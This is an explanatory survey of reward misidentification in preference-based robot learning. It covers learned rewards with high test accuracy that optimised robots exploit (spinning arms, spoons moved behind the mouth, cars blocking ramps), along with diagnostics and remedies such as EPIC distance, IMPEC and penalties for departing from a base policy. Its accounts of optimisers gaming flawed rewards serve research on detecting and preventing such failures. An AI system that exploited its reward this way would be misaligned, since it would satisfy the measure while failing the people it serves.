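Test accuracy measures how well a learned reward ranks ordinary trajectories, but a robot searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward. Even rare overestimates matter in that search. Suppose the learned reward ranks 10,000 possible trajectories correctly, except for ten bad ones that it puts at the top. A random pair includes one of the ten only about 0.2% of the time, so test accuracy is about 99.8%, but the robot always chooses a bad trajectory.

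A learned reward can predict held-out comparisons well but produce bad behaviour when a robot optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this failure *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The speed-only reward failed in this way because it lacked a smoothness feature. Tien and colleagues also found the failure in neural networks that had all the information they needed.

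### High accuracy and bad behaviour

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories, ranging from excellent to useless, and 52,326 pairs to compare. They used the true reward to label every pair without error. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units on these labels, then trained a robot on the learned reward for a million steps. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

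| Task | Test accuracy | Task success with the learned reward | Task success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The network had correctly learned to score a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. Good trajectories in the training data had slightly higher joint speeds than bad ones, so the network gave a small bonus for speed. Spinning raised joint speeds far beyond any in the data, and the bonus grew with them.

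The error in feeding came from a missing absolute value. Suppose that d is the distance from the mouth to the spoon in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind the mouth. The reward should contain −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −d:

| Position of the spoon | d | −\|d\| | −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | 30 | −30 | −30 |
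| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two formulas agree everywhere in front of the face, where most of the training trajectories were. But the learned reward was higher for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

The scratching robot made a similar error with signed distances. Its learned reward also favoured certain commands to two of the joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tip near the itch.

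Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in scratching. In Reacher, the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

### Test pairs that break the pattern

Held-out accuracy is still worth checking first, because a reward that can't predict choices isn't worth optimising. Researchers should hold out whole trajectories, as Tien and colleagues did, so that the network is tested only on trajectories it hasn't seen. But their test trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as their training trajectories. Fast spinning was rare in both sets, so the test could not reveal the error.

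A stronger test includes pairs in which features that usually occur together do not. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reward a robot for handling the larger of two cubes. In the pulling task, the larger cube was always red during training. A network that learned from images and choices was right on 100% of new pairs with the same colours, but on only 5% after the researchers swapped the colours, because it had learned to reward handling the red cube.

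A researcher has to suspect a correlation before building a test that breaks it. With two cubes, colour is easy to suspect, but few people would have thought to test whether the learned reward included a bonus for joint speed when an arm was reaching.

### Optimising the reward

Optimising the learned reward can reveal unexpected errors in it. The researcher should judge the resulting behaviour by a measure that was not used to fit the reward, such as task success, the number of collisions, or ratings from people who watch the robot. A high learned reward is not evidence of success, because optimisation would find high-scoring behaviour even if the reward were wrong.

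In many studies, the robot and the reward model learn together, and the researchers report how well that robot performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* warns that the final reward may still fail to train a new robot from scratch. Researchers should therefore also test the reward by training at least one new robot with it.

A learned reward can be wrong and still produce good behaviour in one environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example with three states, A, B and C. The person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Testing the reward in several environments, including some where the usual best option is unavailable, would expose this mistake.

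### Telling a bad reward from a failed search

Bad behaviour can also come from a failed search, even when the reward is fine. To check, the researcher can score both the bad behaviour and some known good behaviour with the learned reward. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong, and a better search would only make the behaviour worse.

Tien and colleagues compared robots trained on the learned reward with robots trained on the true one:

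| Task | Learned reward: robot trained on it | Learned reward: robot trained on true reward | True reward: robot trained on learned reward | True reward: robot trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the higher score to the worse robot. In a fourth task, in which a simulated robot runs, the better robot got the higher score. With the most training data, the learned reward gave 816 to the robot trained on the true reward and 191 to the robot trained on the learned reward. The robot trained on the learned reward ran badly because its training had failed to find behaviour that this reward scored much higher.

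Outside a simulation, there is no robot trained on the true reward to compare against. A demonstration or the best trajectory from the comparisons so far could be used instead.

### Finding the inputs that drive the reward

Once a reward has failed, a *saliency map* can help explain why. It shows how much the learned reward would change if a given input rose slightly at a given moment of a trajectory. Tien and colleagues also plotted how much each input varied over the trajectory, because an input with a small slope can still have a large effect on the reward if it varies widely. In an invented example, a slope of 0.1 on joint speed adds 5 to the reward when the speed rises by 50, while a slope of 1 on distance from the target adds only 0.2 when the distance rises by 0.2.

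These plots explained why the arm spun. The slopes for joint speed were small, but the speeds varied enormously. In feeding, the slope of a correct reward would change sign when the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned slope stayed nearly constant.

With a linear reward, the weights are the slopes, so the researcher only has to multiply each weight by the range of its feature. A neural network's slopes vary from state to state, so a map made from one trajectory can miss problems elsewhere. The best trajectory to map is therefore the optimised one, where overestimates are most likely.

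### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers can also compare a learned reward to another reward without training a robot. *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), developed by Gleave and colleagues, measures how closely two rewards agree, ignoring differences that cannot change which behaviour is best.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number is one such difference. Another is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the robot enters a state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. In a long task these bonuses cancel except for the starting state's, which the robot can't change.

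To calculate the distance, the researcher chooses a collection of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The calculation removes shaping from both rewards by subtracting averages, then finds the correlation ρ between what remains:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) describes this distance geometrically. If shaping is removed from each reward and the result is scaled to an arrow of length one, the EPIC distance is half the distance between the arrows' tips.

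The result depends on which transitions the researcher chooses. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards for two network sizes, first on states in the training data and then on states that robots reached by optimising the rewards. The correlations below follow from the formula.

| Network | Distance on training states | Correlation | Distance on optimised states | Correlation |
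|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| Three hidden layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network looks slightly better on the training states, but its reward is uncorrelated with the true one on the states that matter for behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, but only if the collection covers every transition that the best *policy* (rule for choosing actions) under either reward would make. The limit is also looser when some transitions are much more common under those policies than in the collection. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a broad collection of plausible transitions, such as those from random actions. These would seldom include a fast, sustained spin, so it makes sense to add transitions from the optimised robot.

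With a real person, there is no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because rewards that agree are more likely to be right. Disagreement is evidence of a problem, but rewards learned from similar trajectories may agree because they share the same mistake. For example, networks trained only on trajectories with the spoon in front of the face could all learn the same signed distance.

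### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues varied the training conditions to see what affected the failures. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 inputs were distractor features, including joint angles and speeds. Removing all of them greatly improved behaviour, and performance worsened almost linearly with the number left in. In the feeding task, removing distractor features didn't help, because the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a feature the network needed.

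In one test, a small share of wrong answers also made the robot behave far worse than it did with perfect answers, although the learned reward's test accuracy was at least as high. The answers came from a simulated person who followed the Bradley–Terry model and was wrong less than 3% of the time. With noisy answers, more comparisons seemed to make the behaviour even worse. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

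Hiding some of the causes of the person's preferences from the network had the largest effect. In the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network could observe everything that affected the true reward, but only 4% of the time when it could not observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97% success rate is much higher than the 60% in the main feeding experiment, so success also depends heavily on other details of training.

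A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because the reward indicated when food had reached the mouth. The person's comparisons also depended on the food, but a reward network that couldn't observe it had to fit them using joint angles and other irrelevant inputs. This failure was easier to detect than the others because the learned reward was already at a distance of 0.684 from the true one on the training states, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06.

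### A motion the network could not learn

Itch scratching provides the clearest evidence for hand-coded features. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the arm close enough to the itch, has moved far enough since the previous contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained everything needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position. Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, larger networks and perfect answers, and they also removed distractor features, but the robot still failed to scratch the itch.

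They then added one hand-coded input, "scratched", which indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratch. Performance improved greatly. The optimised robot's states and actions also stayed closer to those in the training data, with a measure of the difference falling from 15.6 to 8.6.

Tien and colleagues suspect that the network relied on simple correlations that held throughout a trajectory instead of learning a rule that combined several inputs. For example, being near the itch is usually good, and it predicts most comparisons even if the network can't detect a scratch. The indicator already combines those inputs, so the network only has to learn that scratching is good.

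The indicator was unusually helpful because the researchers knew exactly how a scratch was defined in the true reward. A designer working with a real patient would have to guess the distances and forces, and a wrong guess could leave out scratches that the patient likes. Still, a network couldn't learn the rule from 52,326 answers, even though a person can state it in a sentence. A designer who can write such a feature should do so, even if a network learns the rest of the reward.

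### Wider coverage and better questions

The most direct remedy is to include the missing kinds of trajectory in the comparisons. If spoons sometimes passed behind the mouth in the training data, −d would predict the wrong choices, and the network would have to learn a formula closer to −|d|. It is hard to know which kinds are missing, so many researchers collect new trajectories from the optimised robot.

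Tien and colleagues tested this approach in a preliminary experiment. In each round, they trained a robot on the current reward, compared ten of its trajectories with each other and with older ones, and updated the reward. After 50 rounds, the reward's test accuracy was still high, but the robot still behaved poorly. Asking about the robot's own behaviour can expose a case where the reward is too high, but the robot may find another such case the next time it is trained, so the researcher has to repeat the checks after each round.

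Removing inputs known to be irrelevant takes little effort, and it worked well in Reacher. However, the designer has to know which inputs don't matter to this particular person, and removing them can't fix errors in how the network uses a relevant input.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the harder case in which the learner has only a fixed collection of trajectories. In three of their six grid-world tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Since successful agents stop at the goal, a network may learn to reward calm water, which an agent can achieve by standing still anywhere.

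The IMPEC method ranks trajectories from best to worst. It selects the trajectory whose place in the ranking would be most informative, and the person compares it with trajectories already ranked until its place is clear. The method infers the remaining comparisons from these answers, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. With a binary search, ranking 30 trajectories takes at most 119 answers and determines the order within all 435 pairs.

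Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with fitting a reward to random pairs, giving both methods the same total number of questions. They averaged each result over five runs.

| Task | Return with random pairs | Return with IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Walk to the goal past moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Cross lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
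| Cross lava to a goal that moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The averages mostly reflect how often a run learned the wrong goal. In a further test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 with random pairs (p = 0.082), which is promising but not conclusive. Choosing individual pairs by information gain or volume removal gave no statistically reliable improvement over random pairs, so asking good questions about a fixed collection is not enough by itself. Random pairs needed ten times as much data to produce results as consistent as IMPEC's.

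The simulated answers contained little noise, and Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to mistakes. One wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place, and the method then infers many wrong comparisons from it.

To address this problem, Hwang and colleagues collect a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Unlike the feature questions described earlier, this doesn't require a list of features. A language model converts the sentence into a direction in the network's feature space. Training then encourages the network to attribute the choice to differences along that direction, and penalises other differences between the two trajectories.

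The table shows accuracy with images. The last two columns are for networks trained on all four tasks together, in which the larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for pushing and placing.

| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped colours | Four tasks, swapped colours | Four tasks with reasons, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
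| Push | 1.000 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Place | 0.980 | 0.460 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

Training on four tasks helps a great deal, because colour does not predict the right choice in every task. Adding reasons removes most of the remaining errors. In a separate test without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 0.540 to 0.783. But a program wrote these reasons from the true cause of each choice, and real people may give vague or mistaken ones.

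### What a small prediction error guarantees

Mathematical results also show that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies language models trained by gradually changing the probabilities of their outputs. It proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models with those accuracies for which training with the more accurate one increases the true reward much more slowly. This can happen if the more accurate reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model currently produces.

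A guarantee becomes possible if the robot stays close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For a new policy, let G be its improvement over the base policy in average learned reward, and T its improvement in average true reward. Both are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Then

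T ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is 10, for example, if the new policy visits its states and actions 11 times as often as the base policy does, on average. The theorem has two conditions: r must be positive, and the new policy must never do anything in any state that the base policy would never do there. The averages give less weight to later rewards.

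Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy improves the learned reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the theorem guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.43 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the true reward could still fall by up to 0.42 standard deviations. If the new policy spins the arm, which the base policy almost never does, χ² would be so large that the guarantee would be useless.

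In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. In the same two examples, their bound gives an improvement of at least 0.46 and a fall of at most 0.41, so the earlier theorem was already close to the best possible. They can improve the guarantee further if the true reward is linear in known features, which rules out many of the worst cases. The weights of the worst remaining reward also show which features the policy is most vulnerable to. A good list of hand-coded features therefore makes the policy's behaviour safer, in addition to making the weights easier to learn.

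Other guarantees have the same limitation. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of policies based on rewards learned from a fixed dataset, but the bound becomes meaningless if the data do not cover the relevant actions. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is also hard to apply exactly, because r depends on the unknown true reward. Test accuracy doesn't provide r, because it concerns whole trajectories while r concerns individual moments.

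The theorem does suggest a practical remedy, subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. Tien and colleagues had tried a similar penalty, and it made behaviour worse. Their penalty came from a separate network that estimated how unfamiliar each state and action was. They trained it in advance and left it fixed, so the robot could exploit that network's mistakes as well. Laidlaw and colleagues keep updating the corresponding network as the robot's behaviour changes, which is probably much of the reason their results were better.

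### Why hand-coded rewards need the same checks

Hand-coded features don't prevent any of these failures by themselves. A designer can forget an absolute value or omit a feature as easily as a network can learn the wrong feature. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes another risk. The true measure of a task is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. This gives a robot too little guidance, so designers replace it with a more detailed reward. If they keep adjusting that reward until one robot behaves well, it may overfit to that robot's training.

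Laidlaw and colleagues tested hand-written rewards in three simulations. The traffic reward was for average speed, which is a sensible measure of ordinary driving. It led automated cars to block the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The pandemic reward left out the political downsides of restrictions, and the insulin reward prioritized saving money. The table shows the true reward under each policy, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

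| Task | Base policy | Hand-written reward | Hand-written reward with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, optimising the hand-written reward gave far worse results than leaving the base policy alone. With the penalty, all three policies beat the base policy, although the pandemic policy remained far from the best possible. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

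A short list of hand-coded features is easier to check when its weights are readable, but someone reading them can't tell which features are missing. In the traffic example, the formula was clear, but the problem appeared only when the cars optimised it.

Tien et al., Chen et al. and Hwang et al. all used simulated respondents, so their studies can't show how often misidentification occurs with real people. Real people make mistakes, and simulated mistakes made the problem worse, but people can also notice strange behaviour that no one thought to measure. A person who compared the spinning arm with a successful reach would immediately see that the reward was wrong.
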